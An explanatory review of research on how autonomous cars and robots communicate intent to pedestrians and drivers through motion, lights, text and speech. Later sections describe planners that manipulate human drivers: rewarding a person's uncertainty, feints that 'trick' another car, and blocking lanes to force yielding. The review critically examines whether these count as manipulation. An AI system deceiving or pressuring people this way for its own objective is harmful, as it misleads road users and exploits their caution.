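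Four-way stops produce a milder form of the problem. According to Stockholm University, self-driving cars stop at the intersection and then take a very long time to go. Sometimes they start at the same time as another car, then stop again. The other driver correctly expects the car to let somebody go first and eventually take its turn, but she can't tell when it will stop waiting and go. Brown and colleagues point out that a difference of one second can change what a movement means, because the movement may then follow someone else's move instead of preempting it. For example, a car that edges forward while everyone is still is claiming its turn, but one that does so just after another car has started is contesting that car's turn.

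Pelikan proposes that the machine respond faster. If people are making room for it, it should accelerate promptly, because the offer soon lapses if it gets no response. This requires no added message, but the software has to recognize the offer, and in the residential street it apparently did not recognize two adults waving.

News reports of robotaxi incidents rarely record this sort of mistake. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes CNN's review of hundreds of incidents involving Waymo robotaxis. Most of the incidents it lists are errors by the cars, such as entering construction zones, driving into flooded streets or failing to yield. A pedestrian who briefly misjudges a car but isn't hurt has little reason to file a complaint.

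One exception appears in WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Marc Schreiber was in a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, and the car started accelerating as soon as he was past its front. He was "taken off guard" and concluded that the company had made the programming more aggressive, which WSJ confirms. Schreiber had correctly understood that the car was yielding to him, but he expected it to yield for longer because the Waymos he knew had followed traffic laws strictly. This is a real case of the software-update problem mentioned earlier.

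### Signals that nobody sees

People can't learn anything from a movement they aren't watching. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (Lee, Rhee and colleagues, 2020), 37 people walked over virtual crosswalks while a headset recorded the direction of their heads. An automated vehicle approached and either slowed to a stop, either abruptly or gradually, or drove through slowly without yielding. Most of the time people faced straight ahead, even when the vehicle was near. They turned their heads most often when a large vehicle failed to yield.

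If people behave like this on real streets, they check a vehicle mainly when it does something worrying, and they may miss a subtle movement meant to reassure them. But the headset tracked participants' heads, not their eyes, and the researchers counted a 180-degree range as "front", so participants may have glanced at the vehicle more often than the researchers recorded.

The crossing times weakly support the idea that a prompt, obvious response helps. With large vehicles, people took 8.5 seconds on average to cross when the vehicle yielded abruptly, 9.7 when it yielded gradually and 10.6 when it did not yield. With medium-sized vehicles, the averages were 9.0, 9.1 and 9.6 seconds. Individual times varied by several seconds around these averages, so chance may explain part of the differences.

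*Not all explicit cues help communicate* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research in which pedestrians felt comfortable and started to cross quickly when a car slowed early and braked lightly, but backed off when it braked harshly. Braking early gives people more time to notice that the car is slowing, without making it look like an emergency.

Motion is even harder to see in the dark. In a virtual-reality experiment set at night, one participant said it was hard to notice whether a vehicle was slowing down or speeding up, and that text on the car made this clear.

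### Human motives for machine movements

The mother in the airport hall hurried her child past a cleaning robot that seemed to be racing them. At one point it turned slightly toward them, as if to cut them off. The robot probably stopped when its sensors detected people too close and continued when they moved away, which happened to be when the mother and child set off. People made the same kind of inference when they thought a robot arm lacked confidence because it paused, and so did drivers when they called the Sadigh group's merging controller aggressive.

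Describing a machine as if it had human motives isn't always a mistake. Someone who calls a car aggressive may only mean that it will take a gap if she leaves one, which can be accurate. Schreiber used the word to describe the car's programming, not its mood. Assuming a human motive becomes a problem when it leads to a wrong prediction. A person who hesitates at a door will often accept an invitation to go first, but a robot that has stopped because of a sensor fault will not.

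Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tried to use people's readiness to see hesitation. They designed an automated car whose movement would show how confident it was about whether a pedestrian intended to cross. In the experiment, set at night, 26 people aged 18 to 34 stood beside a virtual two-lane street without a crosswalk and had to decide when it was safe to cross. The car always stopped for them, but they didn't know it would.

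In two of the four conditions, the car expressed its confidence through changes in speed. For high confidence, it slowed from 11 m/s to 4, sped up gently to 6, and then stopped. For low confidence, it dropped sharply to 2 m/s and surged to 7 before stopping. In the other two conditions, it braked steadily and displayed the words "Pedestrian Detected" with a figure of 90 or 20 percent. Whenever it stopped, it also projected a green crosswalk onto the road.

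When the researchers asked afterward what the uneven braking had meant, seven people mentioned hesitation or uncertainty. Three thought of a system error, three thought the car had changed its mind, and two mentioned confusion. Participants rated the low-confidence movement as significantly less intuitive than the high-confidence one.

It was reasonable to think the car had changed its mind. A car that slows to 2 m/s and then accelerates to 7 m/s looks as if it was going to yield and now isn't. In the terms of the earlier example, the acceleration is evidence for "going", and it comes just when the pedestrian may have started to walk. The car was yielding throughout, but the movement meant to show its confidence made its next move less clear. Zgonnikov and colleagues' briefly slowing car had a similar defect.

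A designer could hardly fix this by exaggerating the hesitation, since a bigger surge is even stronger evidence that the car is going. Hesitation may work better for a robot arm, because people don't have to step in front of it to find out what it will do. Luo and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment on a robot that made decisions together with people. Those participants trusted the robot about equally whether it expressed its confidence openly or through movement, and they faced much less danger.

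### What lights, words and sounds can add

The pedestrian who was 62 percent sure that a car was yielding needed a sign that would distinguish yielding from slowing for a pothole. Suppose that 90 percent of yielding cars show a certain light, and 10 percent of other cars show it by mistake. Seeing the light raises her belief from 62 to 94 percent, and she can safely go. But this works only if she roughly knows those percentages. If she has no idea what the light means, her belief stays at 62 percent.

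In *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence*, Hart, Yedidsion and colleagues (2018) report that their robots kept getting into the sidestepping dance with people in a university building, so they fitted one with LED turn signals. They tested it in an artificial hallway 17.5 meters long and 1.85 meters wide, where a person and the robot moved toward each other.

The robot always moved to its left, into the side people normally take when they keep right. It began turning only 2.75 meters away, too late for a person to change course, and stopped if it came within a meter of them. The researchers chose these distances so that anyone who ignored the turn signal would come into conflict with the robot. With the signal on, 90 percent of encounters still ended in a conflict. People did not understand the signal, even though they see turn signals every day when driving.

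The researchers then had the robot turn with its signal on at the far end of the hallway, before the person was close enough for the turn to affect them. After this one demonstration, the conflict rate fell to 20 percent. The light and the hallway were unchanged, so people must have learned something from watching. They may have learned what the light meant, or only that this robot was liable to swerve, which would also have made them more careful.

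A colored light is an arbitrary signal, so people need earlier experience with it to know what it means. Spoken and written words are arbitrary too, but people have already learned them. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared signals on a single robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. The researchers made 78 short videos in which the robot approached a crosswalk, turned, passed a pedestrian or started to move. The robot took the same path in every version of a scenario, but its signals differed.

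To signal with body language, the robot leaned or extended its arm in the direction it would turn, stretched forward before advancing, or bowed, crouched or sat to show that it would yield. The other signals were lights, a written phrase such as "TURNING LEFT", and the same phrase spoken aloud. Each of 210 people watched ten videos, chose the robot's next action from six answers, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

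| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body language | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | not significantly different from no signal |
| Speech | 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | 88% | above 5.5 |

Random guessing among six answers would have been right about 17 percent of the time, so people got no useful information from the robot's ordinary movement about what it would do next. Yet they rated their confidence above the middle of the scale. They were misreading the robot without noticing, which is probably more dangerous than being unsure, because people who know they are guessing can wait to see what the robot does.

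Body language tripled the number of correct answers and slightly lowered people's confidence. Both changes were improvements, since people had been far too confident before. Cohen and colleagues had not optimized the movements to be legible, so more legible ones might have helped more.

The high scores for text and speech are limited evidence that people would understand these signals in practice. Picking "Turn Left" from a list after reading "TURNING LEFT" mostly tests reading. Unlike a passerby, the participants had also seen a diagram explaining the robot's different kinds of signal before they started, and they watched enlarged signals on a screen with nothing else to attend to.

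Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, compared how well people understood a robot on video and in person. They filmed a wheeled robot giving five messages, either with a strip of LEDs or with a small humanoid robot called NAO that rode on top, gestured and talked. Online, 97 people watched the videos and passed the attention checks. The researchers then repeated the experiment in person with 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich. The share of correct interpretations fell from 65 percent online to 35 percent in the museum, with a larger drop for the LEDs than for NAO.

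The museum visitors stood in groups of up to 30, and not all had a good view. But viewing conditions on a sidewalk are no better, so the accuracy rates from online videos are best read as upper limits. The ranking of the signals may be more reliable, because words did better than lights in both studies. When the robot was about to turn left, 33 percent of participants understood the yellow light sweeping along its side, while 77 percent understood NAO turning its head, pointing and saying "Turning left."

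Light worked better when an obstacle blocked the robot's way. Seeing a pulsing red light, 77 percent of participants correctly answered that something was wrong, compared with 54 percent when NAO pointed at the obstacle and asked for help, and 28 percent when it made the gestures silently. Most people already know red as a warning, while the yellow light had no such precedent on an indoor robot. The comparison slightly understates how well people understood NAO, because some answered that it was trying to get attention, which is nearly right for a robot asking someone to move an obstacle.

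### Words that answer the wrong question

Text on a vehicle can also be clear but useless. Lyu and colleagues showed 61 people aged 18 to 27 videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h from 80 meters away, and tracked their eye movements. After three seconds the car either kept its speed or braked to a stop four meters from the viewer. The car had a visible driver, no driver, a label saying it was automated, the label and a roof sensor, or the label, the sensor and an animated icon on the front. The icon showed a flashing pedestrian when the car was yielding.

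The car's motion had by far the most influence on when people decided to cross. The label, which identified the kind of vehicle, and the sensor made no significant difference to their decisions, but people looked at them more often and for longer, especially when the car was yielding. With the icon, which showed what the car was about to do, people decided sooner, found the car's behavior clearer and needed to look less.

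The confidence figures in Luo and colleagues' experiment had the same problem. Seven participants thought the percentage showed confidence, six thought it showed how accurately the car had detected them, and four thought it was the battery level. One at first took the display for an advertisement. Even participants who understood the number did not always know what to do with it. Some said they would go at 90 percent and wait at 20, but another felt unsafe at 95. One participant objected, "All I need to know is whether I can cross."

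Participants still preferred the display to the uneven braking by 19 to 7, and they rated the car with the display as safer and more trustworthy. But it's unclear whether the text caused these ratings, because the cars with the display also braked steadily, and the experiment didn't include a car that braked steadily without a display.

All of these channels have practical limits. A driver can't hear a spoken message through a closed window on a noisy street, and some pedestrians can't read the language of a written one. Luo and colleagues' display faced forward, so it became harder to read as the car approached a person at the roadside, when she most needed it. Noise and viewing angle don't affect the touch signal that Che, Okamura and Sadigh combined with a robot's movement, and only the person it concerns can feel it. But she has to be wearing the device, which is realistic for a warehouse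 worker but not for a stranger at a crosswalk.

### When the message and the motion disagree

In Cohen and colleagues' study, adding a second matching signal to speech, text or lights made people more confident in their predictions but not more accurate. Two matching explicit signals produced the highest average confidence, about 6.1 out of 7. This added confidence becomes a problem if the message is false, because people will be more confident in a wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which pedestrians relied too heavily on displays when the car or the display malfunctioned.

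In some videos the signals contradicted each other. For example, the text announced a right turn while the robot's body twisted to the left. Confidence dropped more when body language contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. But it did not fall below the level for no signal, and differences in trust were not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues had expected contradictory signals to do more harm.

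That result may not apply on the street, because the contradiction there is usually between a vehicle's display and its actual movement. In the videos, the body language was itself an added gesture, and nobody had to step in front of the robot to find out which signal was true.

A contradiction with higher stakes occurred in San Francisco in August 2026. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Ben Fisher's two-year-old daughter fell while they were crossing a street, just as a Waymo that had been standing at the stop sign began to move into the intersection. Fisher rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between the car and the child, and the car stopped about 13 feet away. He said the car had appeared to detect them and had displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop.

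Waymo disputes his account, saying that its sensors had detected both of them and that the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it. If so, Fisher misread the start of a movement that was about to end. If the car was still moving, he may have read it correctly. Either way, he had good reason to trust the car's motion over the display.

The earlier numbers show why. Suppose a pedestrian has seen a car's light and is therefore 94 percent sure that the car is yielding, but then it rolls forward. If yielding cars roll forward 5 percent of the time and other cars 90 percent, her confidence that this one is yielding falls to 45 percent. Fisher also had much more to lose than the driver in the crossroads game. With a child lying in the road, even a small chance that the car would keep going was enough reason to act.

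Luo and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. On average, participants thought the steadily braking car seemed more certain than the unevenly braking one, even when its display showed 20 percent confidence. They apparently gave the braking more weight than the number, though the words "Pedestrian Detected" may have reassured them too.

An added signal is most useful when the motion could have several explanations and the signal singles out one of them. For example, a car that is already braking can show a pedestrian icon to make clear that it is yielding rather than slowing for a pothole. The same icon on a car that is creeping forward probably won't persuade people to cross, and could put them in danger if it did.

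Keeping the message consistent with the car's motion is harder when the car replans continually, like the Sadigh group's, because its best plan may change while the light is still on. Designers can delay the message until the car has stopped, as Luo and colleagues did with the projected crosswalk, and hold the car still until the message ends. This wastes time when nobody wants to cross, and it doesn't help people who decide whether to cross while the car is still approaching.

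The other option is to make the motion harder to misread. Brown lists gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping as the elements drivers use to make and accept offers, show urgency and state preferences. A robot waiting for an elevator can stand where people wait for elevators, so that nobody thinks it has broken down. A car can stop well back from a crosswalk and stay there until the people crossing have reached the other side. Fisher would then have had no forward movement to interpret, and Schreiber would not have had to guess how much longer the car would wait.

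## What happens when the same signal is repeated

The first time a driver waits because a car inched toward her, she can only guess what it will do next. She then sees what it does. If it drives on, she has a reason to wait again, but if it backs off whenever somebody else moves first, she has a reason not to. A single success shows only that the movement affected someone who did not yet know what would follow it.

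When a person sees a self-driving car make the same movement many times, her response may become a convention, as when an odd detour came to stand for a color in the Embodied Communication Game. She may instead start to ignore the movement because nothing that matters to her follows it. Or she may exploit what she has learned about the car to go when it isn't her turn.

The outcome depends largely on how a person can use what she has learned from the signal. In the crossroads game, a driver may learn that a car that reverses will yield, so she starts going when she sees one reverse. She and the car both gain, so neither has a reason to change. But she may also learn that a car that inches forward always retreats if she refuses to yield. She then gains by refusing, and the car loses its turn.

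### Influence that wears off

In the first experiment in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, the researchers used a planner of the 2016 kind, which expects the driver to make her best response to the robot's plan. They rewarded it for slowing her down:

$$r_R = -v_H - 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{collision}\}$$

Here $v_H$ is her speed, and the last term subtracts 10 if the cars collide. Each participant met the car 36 times: 12 on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 in a roundabout. Forty-five participants watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

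In the last encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than in the first, and the simulator drivers got significantly farther along the road. The roundabout was an exception online, perhaps because people thought they had the right of way and rarely yielded even at the start. Participants had first practiced without automated cars until they reliably scored like experts, so improved driving skill probably doesn't explain the change. The online participants learned to ignore the car's maneuvers, while the simulator drivers learned to anticipate and avoid them.

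### A model of a person who changes

The planner's human model had no memory, so at the twelfth encounter it still predicted that merging in front of the driver would slow her down. The researchers replaced it with a model in which the robot's past actions change how she responds:

$$u^H_t = \pi_H(x_t, z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = g_s(x_t, u^R_t, u^H_t, z_t, \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = g_l(x_t, u^R_t, u^H_t, \phi_t)$$

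The variable $z$ is her current strategy, such as driving defensively, and $\phi$ is the rules by which she changes it. At first $\phi$ might be "slow down if the car merges in front of me". After several merges it might become "speed up before the car can merge". Earlier methods either keep $\phi$ fixed or leave it out. The 2016 planner is the special case in which $z$ is the robot's upcoming plan.

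The robot can see where both cars are, but it has to infer $z$ and $\phi$ from what she does. It keeps a probability for each possibility and chooses actions partly for their effect on later encounters. It may pass up a merge now if merging would make her harder to influence next time.

Solving this problem exactly is often too slow. For an experiment with a drone, the researchers used an approximation that looks one step ahead and adds a term to the reward:

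$$R_R = \sum_t r_R + \lambda H(b_H)$$

Here $b_H$ is the person's belief about what the drone is trying to achieve, $H$ is the entropy of that belief and $\lambda$ is a weight. The drone therefore gained reward by keeping the person uncertain. In Yang and Mavrogiannis's carrying experiment, the robot's planner instead penalized the partner's uncertainty.

Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while the drone flew across their path. If they didn't let it through, it had to reverse. Each person met two versions of the drone, 25 times per version. One used the older planner and always gave way at the same distance. The other used the new approximation and in practice switched at random between giving way early and late.

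The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing. The researchers noticed that people insisted on going first more often as they got to know the drone with the older planner. That drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The study is therefore better evidence that unpredictability makes people yield than that the older planner lost influence over time.

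Twenty people then drove against three controllers in a simulator, with 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection for each controller. The first was the older planner, the second was the same planner with random noise added to its actions, and the third solved the new framework almost exactly. In both settings, drivers made significantly less progress against the third controller than against the other two. The third controller also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy planner on the highway.

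In the example runs, drivers eventually learned to get past the other two controllers, while the new controller still crossed the intersection first after 30 encounters. But the statistical tests compare averages over all the encounters, so they don't show whether the new controller's influence faded more slowly or was stronger throughout. They also treat repeated encounters with the same person as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence from 20 people.

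Participants rated the new controller as harder to predict than the other two. Adding noise did not work nearly as well, presumably because a car that wobbles can still follow a familiar strategy.

The new controller kept its influence without establishing a convention. An uncertain driver at the crossroads waits, even when the car would have let her through. If the controller keeps her uncertain, the car goes first because she learns little from its movements. A movement that stays uninformative counts as influence under the functional definition, not as a signal.

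### What unpredictability costs

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, measured how people feel about such a car. Thirty people drove in a simulator while an automated car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three controllers. One controller made the car's intentions clear and tended to give way, and another kept drivers uncertain. The third switched to the uncertain style when its recent merges had mostly failed or when drivers seemed to expect it to yield. The table gives participants' median ratings of each controller on a scale from 1 to 7.

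| Controller | Human driver's progress | Comfort | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accommodating | Highest, and rising over time | 5 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | Low | 2 | 2 |
| Switching | Low | 4 | 3 |

The switching controller held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one and lost less of their trust. It still made them tense, and their median discomfort was 5 with both controllers.

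Since the first controller was both predictable and accommodating, either quality could explain why people took advantage of it. Mun and colleagues tried to separate the two in simulation with a car that was predictable but assertive, and simulated drivers made just as much progress against it. They concluded that predictability was the weakness, but they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive after being sure for a while of what the car would do, so the result largely reflects that assumption.

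### Drivers who bully cautious cars

An experiment suggests that a car can be predictable without encouraging people to exploit it. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people play 20 rounds of an online game in which they met an automated car at a one-lane bridge. Whoever started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took.

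For 18 players, the car was always cautious. If a player drove onto the bridge out of turn, the car reversed to avoid a collision. Cooper and colleagues call forcing the car back in this way bullying. Sixteen of the 18 players bullied the car at least once, and all 16 did it again. One had noticed that "the other car would reverse as soon as I crossed the line". This player could rely on that signal and used it against the car. Only 32 percent of the group described their own driving as fair.

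With another 37 players, the car responded to bullying in the next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking it, honking the whole time, until the player could earn no more than two cents. After a fair round, it cooperated again. Of the 31 players who bullied this car at least once, 14 never did so again, a significant difference from the cautious car (p = 0.0016). The car followed a simple rule that players could learn, and once they had learned it, they could earn more by respecting the right of way.

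The punishment comes from a calculation much like the 2016 planner's, with a cap $\theta$ on the player's payoff:

$$\max_{\pi_R} V_R(\pi_R, \pi_H^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_H(\pi_R, \pi_H^*) \le \theta$$

Here $V_R$ and $V_H$ are the payoffs to car and player, $\pi_R$ is the car's policy and $\pi_H^*$ is the player's best response to it. The cap ensures that the punishment hurts the player, and maximizing $V_R$ keeps the car's own loss as small as possible. Without a cap, the car was rewarded only for its own speed, and its best policy was to take the bridge first every time, whoever had the right of way.

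Cooper and colleagues found informally that players did not understand the car's reaction without the horn, but they did not test the horn and the punishment separately. The method would also be hard to use in traffic, because a car rarely meets the same driver twice in a row and would often punish somebody else.

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou looked for signs of exploitation on real roads. In Waymo's recordings, they found 706 cases of a driver changing lanes in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of the Waymo and 9.57 meters in front of human drivers. Most of the difference remained when they compared only cases with similar traffic speeds.

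Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that won't compete for the gap, or may simply have learned that it brakes reliably. Speed is another possible explanation. Cars that cut in front of the Waymo were typically going about 7 km/h faster than it was, compared with about 4 km/h faster for cars that cut in front of human drivers, and a car that is pulling away needs less room. Gaps under 5 meters were rarer in front of the Waymo. Each recording lasts only nine seconds, so it can't show what a driver had learned from earlier encounters.

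Other findings of this kind are disputed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) mentions research in which drivers exploited automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them, and a reply that drivers react to how much they trust the technology, not to how the car drives. To settle this, researchers would need to follow drivers over time as automated cars become more common. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), no large-scale data of this kind exist.

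### Feints and pressure

A planner rewarded for getting a certain response from another driver considers any movement that would produce it, including movements that mislead her or leave her no choice. In a simulation in *How Shall I Drive?*, two cars approach an intersection, and each estimates how aggressive the other is from how it moves. The first car has a cautious reward function, but its planner takes the second car's reaction into account and keeps the first car moving. The second car estimates that the first is aggressive, and yields. The researchers write that the first car "tricks" the second, although the first car's reward function covers only safety and getting across.

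The feint depended on the other car's caution. When the researchers made the other car willing to collide, the first car entered the intersection and then had to back off abruptly. The feint would probably stop working on a person who had seen the car back off a few times.

An AI agent can pressure a person without making them believe anything false. The car in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) blocks a fast driver to make her change lanes, like the Sadigh group's planner, which blocked two lanes. Robots can also influence people to get information. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), they steer people into situations where the person's next action will reveal what they want, even when the person and the robot are competing.

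### Is this manipulation?

The researchers behind the long-term framework use the word themselves. They write that robots influence people by improving their own performance "while manipulating the human's behavior". An engineer may mean only that the robot changes the behavior. The moral objection is more specific and rests on three premises:

1. the planner chooses a movement because of what it will make a person do;
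2. the movement benefits the robot at her expense;
3. it works by misleading or pressuring her, without giving her a good reason to respond.

These planners choose movements for their effects, as does a driver who edges forward to claim her turn. Choosing movements this way therefore doesn't distinguish manipulation from ordinary communication.

Whether the other driver is worse off depends on the car's reward function. In the standard example, the car received a higher reward if she went first, which suited her too. The benefit to her is more doubtful with the highway controller, whose stated goal is to keep her at a safe speed. Its formula contains no safe speed, so the car's reward keeps rising as she slows down, even if she was never speeding.

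The third premise fits some maneuvers much better than others. A reversal gives the driver room. A car across two lanes leaves her little choice but doesn't deceive her, while a feint gives her a false belief. The unpredictable drone is harder to classify, because it created no false belief but kept people from learning what it would do. People needn't announce all their plans, but few would excuse a driver who behaved erratically to make everyone else give way.

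One could object that a planner has no intentions and so can't manipulate anybody. That would be a reason to blame the people who chose the reward, but it makes little difference to a driver who gives up her turn because of a feint.

The usual defense of automated cars that influence human drivers is that everyone who shares a road influences everyone else. Nobody can merge into dense traffic unless other drivers slow down, and a robot that treats people as obstacles may get stuck. This is a good reply to objections to influence itself, but it doesn't justify feints, which drivers also resent from other humans. A person who forces her way in also risks her own safety, whereas an automated car may be empty, and a fleet's software can repeat the same tactic in thousands of cars.

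Repetition may also change how a robot affects a person's autonomy. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that a brief encounter with a social robot can reduce autonomy immediately, though usually reversibly, while long exposure may gradually reshape a person's routines and decisions. Its examples are robots at home and in care, but a commuter who meets the same fleet every day is in a somewhat similar position.

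One practical test is whether a movement would still work if the other driver knew the car's policy. A feint would fail this test, while reversing to make room would pass, as would the punishment on the bridge, which depended on players understanding it. But blocking two lanes would also pass, and so would deliberate randomness, since knowing that a car behaves randomly doesn't reveal what it will do next. The test detects deception but not unfair pressure, so a designer also has to consider how much a maneuver burdens the other driver.

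### The courtesy term

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, build that cost into the planner. Their car minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward, which is mathematically equivalent:

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

$C_R^{\text{self}}$ covers the car's own safety, speed and comfort. $C_H$ is the cost to the human driver, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what it would have been in some alternative situation. A term weighted by $\lambda_c$ penalizes the car for leaving her worse off than in the alternative, but does not reward it for leaving her better off.

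Suppose that cutting in front of a human driver would save the car three seconds and delay her by two. If $\lambda_c$ is 1, her delay counts as two seconds, less than the three the car would save, so the car cuts in. If $\lambda_c$ is 2, her delay counts as four seconds and the car waits. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, cars with a higher $\lambda_c$ left a larger gap when they merged, so the human driver braked less. If she was initially driving faster, they merged behind her. A courteous car turning left waited for her to pass, while a selfish one turned immediately and forced her to brake.

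Whether a "courteous" robot car yields depends on the alternative its behavior is compared with. Sun and colleagues consider a driver who wants to turn right while a robot car approaches from her left. They compare three alternatives: the robot car is absent, it does everything it can to help her, or it carries on as before. With either of the first two, the car slows down and lets her turn. With the third, she would have had to wait anyway, so the car incurs no penalty for making her wait and goes first.

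The courtesy term produced another unplanned reversal when the robot car's lane was blocked and it had to wait for an oncoming human driver to pass. With a high enough weight on courtesy, the robot car backed up to keep the car behind it from getting in her way. This helped her but hindered the car behind, an effect the formula did not include.

The courtesy term penalizes putting pressure on the driver but doesn't forbid it. If the car gains enough, it will still force her to yield. The term also counts only the harms included in the car's model of the driver. If that model includes lost time and hard braking but not deception, a feint and an honest claim to the right of way get the same penalty when each delays her by one second. The simulated planner looked only ten steps ahead, so it also didn't account for what she might learn for the next encounter. A reliably courteous car could be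 as easy to bully as the one on the bridge.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that setting the weight is difficult. They could learn one from human drivers, and adding courtesy helped predict 53 recorded lane changes not used for training. But people may want automated cars to be more considerate than human drivers.

A small weight on such a penalty can even cause confusion. The planner in *How Shall I Drive?* was similarly penalized for departing from what the other driver seemed to want. At low weights the car still went first, by reaching the intersection slightly earlier and "gently forcing" the other to yield. At higher weights it let the other car go first. The two cars needed 43 time steps to agree at the lowest weight, 57 at an intermediate one and 20 at the highest.

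### Cars that adapt to the driver's conduct

Designers can make a car respond to how the other driver behaves instead of fixing how considerate it should be. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in virtual reality with 50 licensed drivers from New York City. Each driver met an automated car at intersections without traffic lights in 12 trials, four with each of the car's three driving styles. The adaptive car used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to yield, and it reconsidered as the situation changed. The yielding car slowed down and crept toward the intersection at a constant speed, whatever the driver did. The third car never yielded.

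Drivers found the adaptive car significantly less stressful and more relaxing than either of the others, and usually said little about it except that it was fine or comfortable. Twenty people described the car that never yielded as aggressive, but it caused no more hesitation than the adaptive one. The yielding car caused the most hesitation. One participant complained, "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not", and another called its slow creeping "pushy aggressive". The car was meant to be considerate, but drivers could equally interpret its movement as an attempt to go next.

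*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) found that drivers' behavior in a simulator also differed significantly between yielding, non-yielding and responsive cars.

The virtual-reality study measured how people felt about each style, but not how they would act once they were familiar with it. All the cars looked the same and appeared in random order, so participants had little chance to learn how any one of them behaved. If drivers discovered that the adaptive car yields whenever they push forward, they might push forward more often. The car on the bridge discouraged this by basing its behavior on the previous round, whereas Yang and colleagues' car responded only to the current encounter.

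## Whether a convention works with other people and in other places

A commuter who meets the same fleet every day can learn what its cars do after they slow down or creep forward. Someone in another city hasn't had those encounters, and the drivers around her may have taught her something different. This suggests a simple argument that signals produced by optimization will not travel:

1. many pairings of actions and meanings would work equally well;
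2. planning or training settles on one of them by accident;
3. people elsewhere may be used to another;
4. so the signal will fail there, or people will take it to mean the opposite.

The first premise is true of arbitrary signals, such as a blue lamp, but much less true of anchored ones, such as backing up to make room. Researchers have tested the claim about accidents mainly in games between machines, where they can repeat the training and compare the results. There is much less evidence about people in different places.

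### Partners trained apart

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies how well agents cooperate with partners they never met in training. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees the other's cards but not her own. Players build a stack of cards in each of five colors, in the right order, for up to 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. A player can spend a hint to point out all of her partner's cards of one color or one number. A hint's literal content is often too little to act on, so good players give hints further meanings, much as drivers do with braking.

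The researchers trained twelve agents by self-play, with the same rules and reward but different random starting points and slightly different networks. Each agent played almost perfectly with the partner it had trained with, but pairs of agents from different runs nearly always failed. In one case, an agent hinted at a color to make its partner discard the first card, and the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

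| Training method | Average score with own partner | Average score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The rules and the reward were the same in every run, so the failures of ordinary self-play are good evidence that training can settle on a code by accident. Training can be made less arbitrary by also having agents predict whether a card is safe to play or discard, which encouraged them to rely on what hints literally revealed. Adding this task alone raised the score with strangers from 2.52 to 17.65.

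### How Other-Play avoids arbitrary codes

Hu and colleagues explain their method with a game that has ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without talking, and they score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Agents trained together will agree on one of the nine. Strangers who each pick one of the nine will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They should both choose the 0.9 lever instead, because it is the only one that stands out.

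*Other-Play* makes training reflect the strangers' position. An agent still plays with a copy of itself, but the algorithm relabels the world at random for one of the two:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabeling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, $\phi$ shuffles the colors.

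The same idea applies to a car with a lamp that is always either blue or green. Suppose the car is equally likely to be yielding or going, and that both parties score 1 if the other driver responds correctly. In self-play, blue can come to mean "you go" and green "I am going", which scores 1 every time. The car could instead signal that it is yielding by reversing, but if reversing lowers the score by 0.1, this averages 0.95, so self-play leads to the color code. Other-Play swaps the colors for one party in half of the encounters. The color code then averages 0.5 while reversing still averages 0.95, so training leads to reversing.

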